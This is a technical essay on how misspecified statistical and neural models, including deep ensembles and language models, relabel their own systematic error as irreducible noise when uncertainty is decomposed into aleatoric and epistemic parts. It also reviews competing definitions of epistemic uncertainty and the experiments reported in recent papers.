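The model adds the whole error to the noise but spreads it evenly over all inputs, because it has only one free variance. At x = ±0.58, where the line crosses the parabola, there is no error, yet the model reports the same variance as everywhere else. At x = ±1 it reports less than a quarter of the actual squared error. Changing the variance rescales confidence at every input at once, so the identity between entropy and loss holds only on average.

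**A variance that depends on the input.** With enough flexibility, the model can rescale its confidence at each input separately, so the identity holds at each input too. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, give the resulting formula, based on Zhang and colleagues' derivation:

reported variance at x = true noise variance at x + (true mean at x − predicted mean at x)²

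The total uncertainty is now right at every input, but wherever the predicted mean is wrong, the model's error is mislabeled as noise. Jiménez and colleagues discuss several changes to training that aim to improve the predicted mean. These can reduce the error, but any remaining error still goes into the variance.

Letting the variance depend on the input can also make the predicted mean worse. If the analyst fits the line and a fully flexible variance together, the best line drops from 1/3 to about 0.15. The log loss gives little weight to errors where the reported variance is large, so fitting the flat middle of the parabola more closely and treating the ends as noisy can lower the loss. The average squared distance between the parabola and the line rises from 0.089 to about 0.12, and the reported variance at x = ±1 rises from 0.45 to about 0.73. Zhang and colleagues cite two studies in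 which neural networks likewise predicted less accurately after researchers added a variance output.

### How recalibration relabels missing error

When a model's forecasts are overconfident, practitioners often correct them after training. The most popular method for classifiers is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) recommended in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. It replaces p with p_β, using the single value of β that minimizes the log loss on labelled data that the model has not trained on. (The temperature is 1/β.)

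Temperature scaling thus lets a model rescale its confidence, as premise 4 requires, even if the original class could not. The rescaled forecasts include every p_β by construction. Once the practitioner has chosen the best β, the average entropy equals the average loss on the calibration data, and any remaining error counts as noise.

For the parabola model with its variance fixed at 0.01, applying the same correction to the Gaussian forecasts gives a best β of about 0.10, which raises the reported variance to 0.0989. The average divergence from the truth falls from 4.44 nats to 1.15. The new forecast is much better because it is no longer overconfident, but the line has not moved, and all of the remaining error is now reported as noise.

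In the threshold example, an overconfident classifier might give label 1 a probability of 99% when x is positive and 1% when x is negative, and be right half the time. Its reported noise is 0.08 bits, but its log loss is 3.33 bits, all of which is error. The best correction is to let β go to zero, which makes every forecast 50%. The error then falls to one bit, and the reported noise rises to one bit. A user who saw only the decomposition would conclude that the labels had become noisier.

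Recalibration can remove the error completely when a forecast is wrong only in its confidence. If a model of a fair coin has settled on a 3/4 chance of heads, letting β go to zero gives exactly the right forecast, and the reported noise rises from 0.81 bits to the true value of 1 bit.

Temperature scaling generally removes the error that a change in confidence can fix and relabels the rest as noise. Mattei and Loureiro explain that the rescaled forecast is the closest to the original, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, of all forecasts with the same entropy, provided the original has a single most likely class. Rescaling never changes the order of the classes, so a classifier that picks the wrong label before recalibration will still pick it afterward. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered the log loss of neural networks and raised the entropy of their predictions.

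Language models show that a model may be able to rescale one kind of forecast but not another. They generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. A typical model can rescale each of these predictions, but this does not rescale the probability of the whole text, which would require a sum over all possible texts. The identity can therefore hold for single words but fail for whole texts. Braverman and colleagues measured this discrepancy in OpenAI's GPT-2. Its average loss on human text was equivalent to choosing among 23.7 equally likely words at each step, while its entropy on text it generated itself was equivalent to choosing among 61.2.

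Here the reported uncertainty is larger than the loss, whereas in the fixed-variance parabola it is smaller. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that this gap shrinks only very slowly with model size on encyclopedia articles and stories, and somewhat faster on computer code. They attribute the gap mainly to errors that accumulate as a model continues from its own output. Such a gap therefore does not directly measure misspecification.

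### What average calibration can reveal

Checks of average calibration compare a model's stated uncertainty with its overall performance, so they are good at finding error that the stated uncertainty leaves out. For example, a 95% interval that contains only 38% of outcomes is clearly wrong, as is a classifier that claims 99% confidence but is right half the time.

Error mislabelled as noise passes the same checks. In the threshold example, the forecast of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated, like the constant 50% forecast for alternating rain, and it would be just as well calibrated if the labels really were coin flips. In the parabola example, the 95% intervals from the line with one free variance contain 96% of outcomes. The log loss doesn't separate error from noise either, since it contains only their sum.

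Comparing the reported and actual error sizes at each input is a stricter test, but it can still miss mislabelled error. It catches the line with one free variance, whose squared errors at x = ±1 are more than four times the reported variance, but misses the version with an input-dependent variance, whose reported variance matches its average squared error everywhere. With the line held at 1/3, that model's 95% intervals also contain at least about 95% of outcomes at every input. In the threshold example, the log loss is one bit at each input, as the model reports.

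Unlike noise, the error has a consistent direction among similar inputs. In the parabola example, almost every outcome near x = 1 lies well above the line, whereas noise would put about half of them below it. In the threshold example, every label is 1 when x is above 1/2, although the forecast for each is 50%. An analyst can see this by grouping the data by input. With many input variables, however, few observations may be close enough together to compare, and the analyst must decide which groups to examine.

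According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier papers that claimed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty usually evaluated their methods by prediction error or accuracy. Those measures cannot show whether a model has reported its own error as noise. The papers did not compare the estimated noise with the true noise, which requires data whose noise level is known, such as simulated data.

A calibrated but misspecified model can still be useful for some purposes. Grünwald and van Ommen call the best-fitting linear model "reliable" because its variance equals its average squared error. *Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) develops the broader idea that a distribution may predict some aspects of a domain reliably but not others. An insurer with many customers whose x values are spread evenly between −1 and 1 could use the linear model's variance to estimate the average squared error across all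 of them, but not to estimate the error for customers near x = 1 or to decide whether a better model would reduce its errors.

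## Whether the error is epistemic: competing definitions

Anyone who says that a model mislabels its error as noise assumes that the error is epistemic, but researchers disagree about whether it is. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR blog post, lists nine schools of thought on the two terms, some of which contradict one another, including on how to classify model error.

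In the threshold example, x determines every label, but logistic regression reports one bit of noise per label no matter how much data it receives. Whether that bit is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the definition.

### Reducible by more data

On the narrowest definition, epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that would disappear with unlimited further data of the same kind. More observations leave the threshold model's forecast at 1/2, so by this definition the bit of uncertainty is aleatoric and the model's report is correct. Some researchers accept this result and, according to the ICLR Blogposts article, define aleatoric uncertainty as the risk that the best model in the class still has with infinite data. Some axiomatic accounts also require all epistemic uncertainty to vanish in that limit, which makes model error aleatoric by elimination.

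The drawback is that "aleatoric" then no longer implies randomness, or that a better model is impossible.

The definition also depends on how people gather the data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that a correct model with exact Bayesian updating should reach the same long-run forecast under any sampling plan that covers the inputs densely, but that misspecification makes the plan matter again. Suppose that in the threshold example all further inputs lie between 0 and 1. Their labels change only once, at x = 1/2, and a steep logistic curve can follow that change. The reported noise at x = 1 then falls toward zero instead of staying at one bit. The same bit is therefore irreducible under one sampling plan and reducible under another. (The new plan makes the forecast worse elsewhere: at x = −1 the model becomes almost certain of label 0, and the true label is 1.)

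Young uses a correctly specified model to prove that this definition can conflict with mutual information. All the training data come from x = 0, where labels are fair coin flips. At x = 1, the label always equals a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The mutual information between the hidden bit and the label at x = 1 is one bit, which no number of observations at x = 0 can reduce but a single observation at x = 1 removes. Young therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can remove from the kind that only data from elsewhere can remove. The threshold example has the opposite problem, because its mutual information is almost zero but a large error remains.

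### Reducible by any means

A broader definition calls error epistemic if any improvement could reduce it, including a better model class. Under this definition the threshold model's bit is epistemic, because adding x² as an input removes it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, also count uncertainty about the model class as epistemic, but they ask what "reducible" means. In one of their illustrations, two classes overlap when the analyst records a single feature and separate once a second is added. *JUCAL* (2026) also notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

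Adding x² enlarges the model class without adding information about the label, since anyone who knows x can calculate x², whereas measuring a new variable can add information. Suppose the analyst has recorded only the sign of x. Half the labels are 1 for either sign, so no forecast based on the sign can do better than 50%. A model with one probability for each sign is correctly specified, and the one bit of noise it reports is correct for that input. Recording x itself would remove that bit too.

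If every improvement counts, both bits are epistemic, and so is almost all other uncertainty. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out that a die roll is random only for models that leave out its microscopic details. In standard quantum mechanics, by contrast, no richer model can remove the randomness of radioactive decay. Under this definition, even a correct model's noise estimate would be mislabelled, so the definition cannot isolate the effect of misspecification.

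### Relative to the modeler

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining models, and aleatory if not. An analyst who has plotted the threshold labels and knows that x² would help should therefore call the bit epistemic, while one who has seen only the model's output may reasonably call it aleatory. Under this definition, the bit can change category when someone looks at a plot, even if the labels and the model stay the same.

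This definition is useful for telling colleagues which uncertainties a project will try to reduce. But software cannot apply it to a posterior, because a posterior doesn't include the improvements the modeler foresees.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) also calls the boundary a modeling choice, but adds "ontological" uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the variables, categories and model class are adequate. Epistemic uncertainty concerns quantities within that framework. Under these definitions, the threshold model's bit would be neither epistemic nor aleatoric. Averaging over several models might not account for it, because the average includes only models that someone has specified.

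### Excess risk

Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare three predictors: the best of any kind, the best in the model class, and the one that the learning algorithm produces from the available data. They call the gap between the best of any kind and the best in the class model uncertainty. The gap between the best in the class and the learned predictor is approximation uncertainty. Both are epistemic. Lahlou and colleagues measure the two together:

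excess risk at x = expected loss of the predictor at x − lowest expected loss of any predictor at x

Excess risk is a model's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss attainable by any predictor, inside or outside the model class, that uses the same recorded inputs. That lowest loss is the aleatoric uncertainty. For the threshold model, the lowest attainable log loss is zero, so its whole bit of loss is excess risk. For the model that receives only the sign of x, the lowest attainable loss is one bit, so the excess risk is zero. Excess risk therefore distinguishes a poor model class from a missing measurement, unlike the two definitions based on reducibility.

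| Definition of epistemic uncertainty | The bit when the model receives x | The bit when it receives only the sign of x |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible by more data of the same kind | Aleatoric | Aleatoric |
| Reducible by any means | Epistemic | Epistemic |
| Reducible by means the modeler foresees | Depends on the modeler | Depends on the modeler |
| Excess risk under log loss | Epistemic | Aleatoric |

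Excess risk also has a weakness as a definition, because it measures error, which is different from ignorance. Before any flips, a coin model with a uniform prior forecasts heads with a probability of 50%. If the coin is fair, the excess risk is zero, even though the model has no data about the coin. The mutual information is 0.28 bits, which seems to describe the model's ignorance better. Another difficulty is that calculating excess risk requires the true distribution or an estimate of the error, which Lahlou and colleagues get by training a separate model.

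Most of the argument about misspecified models holds under any of these definitions. The mutual information still goes to zero, and if the class can rescale its confidence, the average reported noise still equals the true noise plus the model error. The definitions differ on whether the model error is mislabelled when it is reported as irreducible noise. It is mislabelled if epistemic uncertainty means excess risk. If epistemic uncertainty means only what more data can reduce, the label is correct, and the mistake is to infer that no better model exists. Under the modeler's definition, the label is wrong for an analyst who knows of a better class.

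Missing error does not depend on this choice of words, because relabelling the uncertainty cannot widen prediction intervals that are too narrow.

### The car at the fork

Kato and colleagues describe three ways researchers treat misspecification. Some assume that the model class contains the truth, and if they are right, they can safely ignore misspecification. More often, the truth lies outside the class and researchers ignore the problem anyway. Both groups define epistemic uncertainty as the gap between the model's current forecast and the one it would make with unlimited data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman take the third approach, which also includes the gap between that limiting forecast and the truth in epistemic uncertainty.

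A fork in the road shows how much the definition of epistemic uncertainty matters. Suppose half the drivers steer to a position near −1 and half near +1, with a variance of 0.01 around each. A model restricted to one bell curve converges to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.01. With unlimited data, a researcher who ignores misspecification reports no epistemic uncertainty, even though a car that follows the predicted mean drives between the two branches. Kato and colleagues warn that the epistemic estimate from such a model cannot reveal this danger.

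Another difficulty with including the gap to the truth is that its size depends on the loss. Under log loss, the excess risk is 1.61 nats, because the model fits one broad curve to two narrow peaks. Under squared error, the excess risk is zero. The model has the correct mean, 0, and the correct variance, 1.01, so the variance decomposition contains no error to relabel as noise. A loss based on crashes would give another answer. Anyone who calls model error epistemic therefore has to specify which loss matters.

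### Conflicting labels in 2026

Two papers from May 2026 put model error in opposite categories. *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, on wind power forecasting, adds a term to the usual variance formula for misspecified models:

total variance = variance of the means + expected variance + Δ_bias(x)

Δ_bias, the contribution of "limited model expressiveness", is aleatoric in the formula, but Haußmann and colleagues classify the gap between the truth and the best model in the class as "systematic epistemic uncertainty". They say researchers can reduce it only by enlarging the class, improving its built-in assumptions or revising the modeling assumptions.

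Both papers also contain definitions that support the opposite classification. The introduction to the wind power paper says that improved models can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, which would make the bias epistemic. Haußmann and colleagues call a model's expected variance aleatoric, but in the parabola example with one free variance, most of the expected variance is error that counts as epistemic under their own taxonomy.

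The wind power formula also adds a bias term to the usual two-part split of a model's variance, although that split is already exact whether or not the model is correct. The formula works only if "total variance" means the actual average squared error. For the parabola model with its variance fixed at 0.01, the sum at x = 1 is 0.01 + 0.444 = 0.454, which is correct. But if the variance depends on the input, the reported noise is already 0.454, and adding the bias would count it twice.

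An experiment in the same paper shows that reported noise can include epistemic uncertainty even on the narrowest definition. The researchers used three years of hourly British wind power data and trained networks on 10% to 100% of the training set. As the training data increased, the reported epistemic uncertainty fell, as expected, but so did the reported noise. The researchers suggest that networks trained on little data underfit, and that the noise estimate then includes some of the variance the networks fail to explain. If so, more data removed part of what the networks had reported as irreducible.

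### Mutual information as an estimate

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (ICML 2025) proposes replacing the two categories with quantities derived from a decision and a loss function. It defines uncertainty as the expected loss, under the model's forecast, of the action that minimizes that expected loss. This is the forecast's variance under squared error and its entropy under log loss. The reducible part is the average amount by which this uncertainty would fall if the model received unlimited further data, gathered in a specified way.

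Mutual information is only the model's own estimate of that fall, and it can be badly wrong because it assumes that future data will come from the model itself. In the threshold example, if further inputs cover the whole range from −1 to 1, the mutual information is close to zero and more data changes almost nothing, so the estimate is accurate. If they all lie between 0 and 1, the mutual information at x = 1 after 1,000 observations is still close to zero, but the new data would eventually remove almost the entire bit. The estimate misses this effect because the model treats labels between 0 and 1 as coin flips.

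Mutual information still works well for choosing which data to collect. In the paper's simulations with simple, correct models, it was a better estimate of how much one more real observation would reduce uncertainty about the parameters. Data selection usually proceeds a few labels at a time, so this short-run reduction is more useful than the long-run one. In active learning experiments, selecting by mutual information gave better predictions than selecting by total entropy, even though total entropy tended to be the better estimate of the long-run reduction. Methods that target predictions instead of parameters can do better still.

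Deciding whether a model is trustworthy requires comparing its forecasts with outside data. The paper does not recommend using any of these figures for that.

### Axiomatic objections

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023) identify "incoherencies" in both mutual information and expected entropy, and question whether the two should add up to total uncertainty. The ICLR Blogposts article explains one conflict using a posterior split between a two-headed and a two-tailed coin, where mutual information is at its maximum of one bit. But the axioms Wimmer and colleagues propose require epistemic uncertainty to fall as the set of plausible models shrinks, so it should be near zero with two candidates left. It should be highest for a uniform distribution over all coins, where mutual information is only 0.28 bits.

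These objections are good reasons to doubt that mutual information measures ignorance, but answering them would not solve the problem of model error. When the posterior has concentrated on one parameter value, there is no disagreement and only one plausible model, so both approaches give zero. No measure that depends only on the posterior can detect the error, because alternating flips produce the same posterior as fair flips with the same number of heads and tails.

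### Adding the distance from the truth

Some decompositions published in 2026 include an explicit term for the model's distance from the truth. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reverse the usual calculation of expected loss. They draw outcomes from the model and score them with the true probabilities, so the penalty is large when the model predicts things that rarely happen. Under log loss, the average penalty is

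KL(forecast ‖ truth) + mutual information + expected entropy

The last two terms are the standard decomposition. The first, called bias, cannot be calculated without knowing the truth. For the threshold model it is infinite, because the forecast gives a probability of 1/2 to labels that never occur. Under squared error, bias is 0.25, disagreement is almost zero and noise is 0.25. The true noise is zero, so the noise estimate still includes the error that the bias term reveals.

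Alamri and colleagues also show that whether disagreement among a group of models counts as epistemic can depend on how people use the models. It does if they will deploy one of the models but don't yet know which, but if they deploy the average forecast as a single model, the same disagreement becomes part of that forecast's entropy. However, they cite Sale and colleagues (2026), who maintain that the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is sound and attribute the difficulties to current mathematical frameworks.

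*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* keeps excess risk as the epistemic term and divides the rest of the loss into specification uncertainty, which a more complete input would remove, and residual aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain. For example, a language model asked "Who won the race?" could reduce specification uncertainty by asking which race the user means. The threshold model's bit is epistemic under this scheme, but it is specification uncertainty when the analyst has recorded only the sign of x.

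The authors tested their estimates on 1,000 pairs of questions, each with an intact version and an incomplete one. With one small language model, the specification estimate ranked the incomplete question above an intact one about 78% of the time, compared with 52% for the epistemic estimate (chance is 50%).

In practice, though, the true distribution is unknown, so the authors use the posterior's candidate models in its place. The epistemic term then becomes mutual information again. For the threshold model, this estimate would again give almost no epistemic uncertainty and one bit of noise, even though the underlying definition attributes the whole bit to the model's error.

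## Neural networks and deep ensembles

The straight line and the logistic regression fail because they are too simple, and large neural networks seem to avoid this problem. In 1989 Cybenko, and separately Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, proved that a network with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. If a model class contains the truth, or something very close to it, there is almost no model error to mislabel as noise, and with enough data the reported noise approaches the true noise.

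Jiménez and colleagues, who argue that systematic error inflates noise estimates, accept that the gap between the truth and the best member of the class vanishes for such networks. The objection therefore holds for a learner with a flexible enough network, unlimited data and exact inference. Real networks fall short of this ideal because most regression networks make a restrictive assumption about the shape of the noise, and training does not reach the best possible weights.

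### The assumption in the output layer

A classifier outputs one probability per class, which can represent any distribution over the classes. A regression network usually outputs the mean of a bell curve, and sometimes its variance, so it can represent only bell curves. Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression*, point out that a larger network has the same limitation. Adding hidden units makes the mean more flexible, but the forecast is still a single bell curve.

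They generated outcomes with two peaks, like the positions of drivers at a fork in the road, and fitted a Bayesian network with a fixed noise variance. Its epistemic uncertainty vanished wherever there were training data because the network had learned the correct mean, even though that mean lay between the two peaks. A normalizing flow, which uses a network to reshape a simple distribution into a more complex one, reproduced both peaks. However, flows need more memory and computing time, and arguably more data.

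In another experiment, the joint distribution of the two outputs had two peaks, but each output looked Gaussian when plotted alone. An analyst who glanced at the data would have had no reason to doubt the usual assumption that the outputs are independent Gaussians.

Cervera and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that a classifier's model class contains the truth. If it does, any lasting error in a large classifier must come from its training.

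### Error that training leaves behind

Jiménez and colleagues use the term "estimation bias" for the gap between the best member of the class and the average forecast of networks trained on different data sets with different random seeds. Lahlou and colleagues attribute the gap to several causes, including penalties on large weights, early stopping and limited computing time. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, also favors some solutions over others in ways that researchers do not fully understand. A network trained on little data may also use only part of its capacity.

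A change to the parabola example shows the effect of a penalty. Suppose the analyst adds x² as an input, so that the class contains the true curve, and fits its weight c, whose true value is 1. The fit minimizes the average squared error plus λc², a penalty called weight decay. With unlimited data the solution is

c = V / (V + λ)

where V is the variance of X², 0.0889. If λ is also 0.0889, then c is 1/2 and the fitted curve is only half as steep as it should be. The average squared error of the predicted mean is (1 − c)²V, or 0.022. An analyst who estimates the noise variance from the residuals gets 0.01 + 0.022 = 0.032, more than three times the true value, although the model class contains the truth. Every seed reaches the same solution, so an ensemble of such models would show no disagreement.

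A Gaussian prior on c has a similar effect when data are few, but its influence relative to the average loss falls as 1/n. The influence of weight decay with a fixed λ does not fall, so the analyst has to reduce λ as the data grow. Bias that shrinks with more data is epistemic even by the narrowest definition, so reporting it as noise is wrong.

### What disagreement between seeds measures

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in 2017. A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data but with different random seeds, which set each network's initial weights and the order in which it receives the data. The ensemble's forecast is the average of its members' forecasts. Practitioners often treat the members as approximate draws from a posterior and apply the usual decompositions, with disagreement among members as the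 epistemic part.

For a predicted mean ŷ that depends on the data set D and the seed γ, Jiménez and colleagues split the total variance into two parts:

Var(ŷ | x) = E_D[Var_γ(ŷ | x, D)] + Var_D(E_γ[ŷ | x, D])

Procedural uncertainty is the variation in predictions between seeds when the data stay the same. Data uncertainty is how much the average prediction over seeds would change if researchers collected a new data set of the same size. Neither includes bias, which is the distance between the truth and the average prediction over all data sets and seeds. A deep ensemble has only one data set, so its disagreement estimates only procedural uncertainty. Training more members makes this estimate more precise but does not measure data uncertainty or bias.

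In the threshold example, every member of an ensemble of logistic regressions ends up with the same forecast of about 50%, because the log loss has a single minimum. The ensemble's estimate of the noise is therefore one bit, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero. A Bayesian posterior would at least give mutual information of about 1/n nats.

Now suppose that each member is a network with one S-shaped hidden unit. Its forecast can jump sharply, but as x increases it can still only rise or only fall. With unlimited data, training can approach two equally good solutions. One gives label 1 a probability of 1/3 when x is below 1/2, since a third of the labels there are 1, and a probability near 1 when x is above 1/2. The other solution is the mirror image. If half the seeds reach each solution, the ensemble gives these results:

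| Distance of x from zero | True label | Members' forecasts | Average forecast | Reported noise | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | 1 | Half 1/3, half 1 | 2/3 | 0.46 bits | 0.46 bits |
| Less than 1/2 | 0 | All 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.92 bits | 0 |

Near the ends, the two solutions differ, and the ensemble reports some of its ignorance. In the middle, they make the same error, so the ensemble reports only noise. An exact posterior would usually do worse, because with enough data it would favor one solution almost completely, as it does for the coin with two equally wrong values. A network with two hidden units can represent the true rule, so its error can go to zero. (Members from different model classes, or members trained jointly, need not share their errors in this way.)

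### Noise estimates where the fit is poor

Jiménez and colleagues tested deep ensembles on simulated data, for which they knew the true noise. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome is

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise, with noise variance x⁴

Below x = 0.4 the noise is very small, but the curve oscillates about seven and a half times. Above 0.4 the curve falls smoothly, while the noise variance rises from 0.03 to 1. Correctly divided, the uncertainty would therefore be mostly epistemic below 0.4 and mostly due to noise above it.

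Each of the ensemble's 10 networks outputs a mean and a variance. As with the parabola and an input-dependent variance, the learned variance should equal the true noise plus the squared error of the mean. (The preprint's main text has the outcome y in place of the true mean, which would count the noise twice, but its appendix has the correct formula.)

On the left, the ensemble's networks failed to follow the curve and estimated substantial noise where there was almost none. They also disagreed little there, so the epistemic estimate gave little indication of the misfit. Jiménez and colleagues suggest this may be because the outcomes lay roughly symmetrically around the fitted curve, as noise would.

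They drew 20 data sets and trained 10 networks on each to find out how much variation the ensemble missed. The spread of these 200 networks, which they call the reference distribution, includes both data and procedural uncertainty. They also tested seven other methods. Bootstrap ensembles train each member on a random sample of the data, and Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units. Variational inference, the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximate a Bayesian posterior over the network's weights. A Gaussian process puts a prior directly on curves, and deep evidential regression trains a single network to output its own epistemic uncertainty.

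The table shows averages over the test inputs after training on 500 points. The epistemic figure is the square root of the average reported variance, so it has the same units as the bias.

| Method | Reported epistemic uncertainty | Bias of the predicted mean | Error in the noise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
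| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Variational inference | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Gaussian process | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Deep evidential regression | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.61 | 0.13 | 1.94 |

For six of the eight methods, the bias was larger than the reported epistemic uncertainty. The deep ensemble reported only about half the spread of the reference distribution.

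Jiménez and colleagues write that the epistemic estimates of all the methods fall below the reference, but their table puts the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo far above it. They attribute these high values to a failure to learn the data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo should come closest to exact Bayesian inference, yet its noise estimates were off by 1.94 on average, when the true standard deviation never exceeds 1. This error probably comes more from the sampler than from Bayesian inference itself.

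When the training set grew from 100 to 500 points, the deep ensemble's average error in the noise estimate fell from 0.24 to 0.12. The estimate improved on the right but stayed too high on the left. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that more data do not correct this error, but the experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Six of the oscillations lie below x = 0.1, where only about 3% of the inputs fall. A training set of 500 therefore has about 15 points there, too few to trace the curve without knowing its formula. The result shows that a network's noise estimate can include error caused by a lack of data, but a much larger training set might remove that error.

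### New York taxi trips

Jiménez and colleagues also used records of 1.2 million New York taxi trips to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration from 14 inputs. They trained each method on 1% of the trips. They divided the records into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each to build the reference distribution. The deep ensemble's average epistemic variance was 0.0083. The variation across seeds was 0.0096, and the total variation across seeds and data sets was 0.0129, so the ensemble captured most of the procedural uncertainty but missed the contribution of the data.

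The taxi experiment gives weaker evidence that bias inflates the noise estimate. The true noise in taxi trips is unknown, so the researchers used the estimate from five networks trained on all 1.2 million trips instead. That estimate averaged 0.1218, almost the same as the 0.1222 from the deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data. The two estimates differed more where the model was less accurate. But any error that networks of this type make even with the full data would raise both estimates, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

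### Calibrating the spread

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, replies that epistemic uncertainty can still be trustworthy in a narrower sense. At each input, a posterior or an ensemble gives a whole distribution of forecasts, Π(X). Hoarau calls a model epistemically calibrated if, for every such distribution Ψ,

P(Y = 1 | Π(X) = Ψ) = mean of Ψ

Epistemic calibration requires that, among all inputs that receive the same distribution of forecasts, label 1 occurs at a rate equal to the mean forecast. Suppose an ensemble gives each of 200 patients an average risk of illness of 50%. For 100 of them, every member predicts 50%, and for the other 100, half the members predict 10% and half predict 90%. Ordinary calibration requires that about 100 of the 200 patients fall ill, while epistemic calibration requires about 50 in each group.

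Hoarau proves that the spread of an epistemically calibrated model's forecasts gives no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives. By definition, the probability of label 1 given the whole distribution of forecasts is the mean of that distribution. Two inputs with the same mean forecast therefore have the same probability of label 1, even if their spreads differ, so a wide spread cannot indicate that the mean is biased.

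Hoarau describes this result as complementary to the claim that epistemic estimates are incomplete. The two are compatible because Jiménez and colleagues compare a forecast with the true probability at each input, while Hoarau compares it with an average over all inputs that receive the same distribution of forecasts. In the threshold example with logistic regression, half the labels are 1, and the posterior eventually puts all its weight on a forecast of 1/2 at every input. The model is then epistemically calibrated and reports no epistemic uncertainty, but its forecast is wrong by 1/2 everywhere.

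An equivalent condition is that the reported variance equals the average squared distance between the members' forecasts φ and the actual frequency r. But that distance is

E[(r − φ)²] = (r − mean of Ψ)² + variance of Ψ

The variance appears on both sides of the condition and cancels, so the condition tests only the mean. In the threshold example, an ensemble with half its members at 0% and half at 100% for every input would also pass, even though its variance is the largest possible. Epistemic calibration therefore does not show that the reported amount of epistemic uncertainty is right.

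The experiments illustrate this limitation. Hoarau trained classifiers on compressed versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, to recognise one category at a time. Deep ensembles had epistemic calibration errors of about 0.01 or less, but their accuracy was between 88% and 92%, close to the 90% that a classifier would achieve by always answering "no".

Hoarau also found that Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated on simulated data that suited it, but poorly calibrated on the photographs. Hoarau attributed the poor calibration to the model's linear boundaries, which would link it to misspecification, but the poor average comes from a single category, trucks, with an error of 0.24. The error rounds to zero in the other nine categories.

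### Language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report that uncertainty estimates fail for language models, but misspecification has not been shown to cause any of these failures.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, used questions with more than one correct answer. For example, heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers to a question asking for one component of the fire triangle. They estimated from how often each fact appears in English Wikipedia that the three answers should have probabilities of 35%, 36% and 29%. They measured a model's true error as the divergence of its answer probabilities from these estimates, which is its excess risk under log loss.

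A further test scored uncertainty estimates by how often they correctly ranked two questions by true error, where guessing would score 0.5. The mutual information among three language models scored at least 0.85 on questions with a single correct answer, but about 0.5 and 0.6 on two sets of ambiguous questions. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on the unambiguous questions but at most 0.67 on the ambiguous ones.

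Their explanation does not involve misspecification, because they assume the model class can represent the true distribution. A forecast that spreads its probability over several answers must be wrong if only one is correct, but it may be perfect if several are, and no calculation from the forecast alone can distinguish the two cases. Mutual information has the same problem. Ensemble members that are each certain of a different answer have the highest possible mutual information, but their average forecast may match the truth exactly. This is also a reason to doubt Jiménez and colleagues' recommendation that users treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty.

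The study is limited as evidence about deep ensembles because its three models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, have different architectures and training data, so they are not different seeds of one network. Wikipedia counts are also only a proxy for the true answer distribution, and Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown language models would approach these frequencies with unlimited data.

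*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a proxy by simulating cases whose exact probabilities can be calculated. In one task, a model reads a memo about a scientific paper and estimates the chance of acceptance without seeing some of the factors that decide the outcome. As the number of labelled examples in the prompt rose from 0 to 50, the average divergence of GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts from the true probabilities grew from 0.20 to 0.41 nats. For Jev, a model designed for such decisions, it fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Dai and colleagues did not determine why Luna's forecasts got worse, and they did not measure epistemic uncertainty, so the result does not show misspecification.

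The answer to a vague question is uncertain because the question leaves out information. According to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a language model may commit to one interpretation of an ambiguous question and answer it consistently. Its measured uncertainty is then lower than on questions it gets wrong. Some models detect the ambiguity better when they state their confidence in words.

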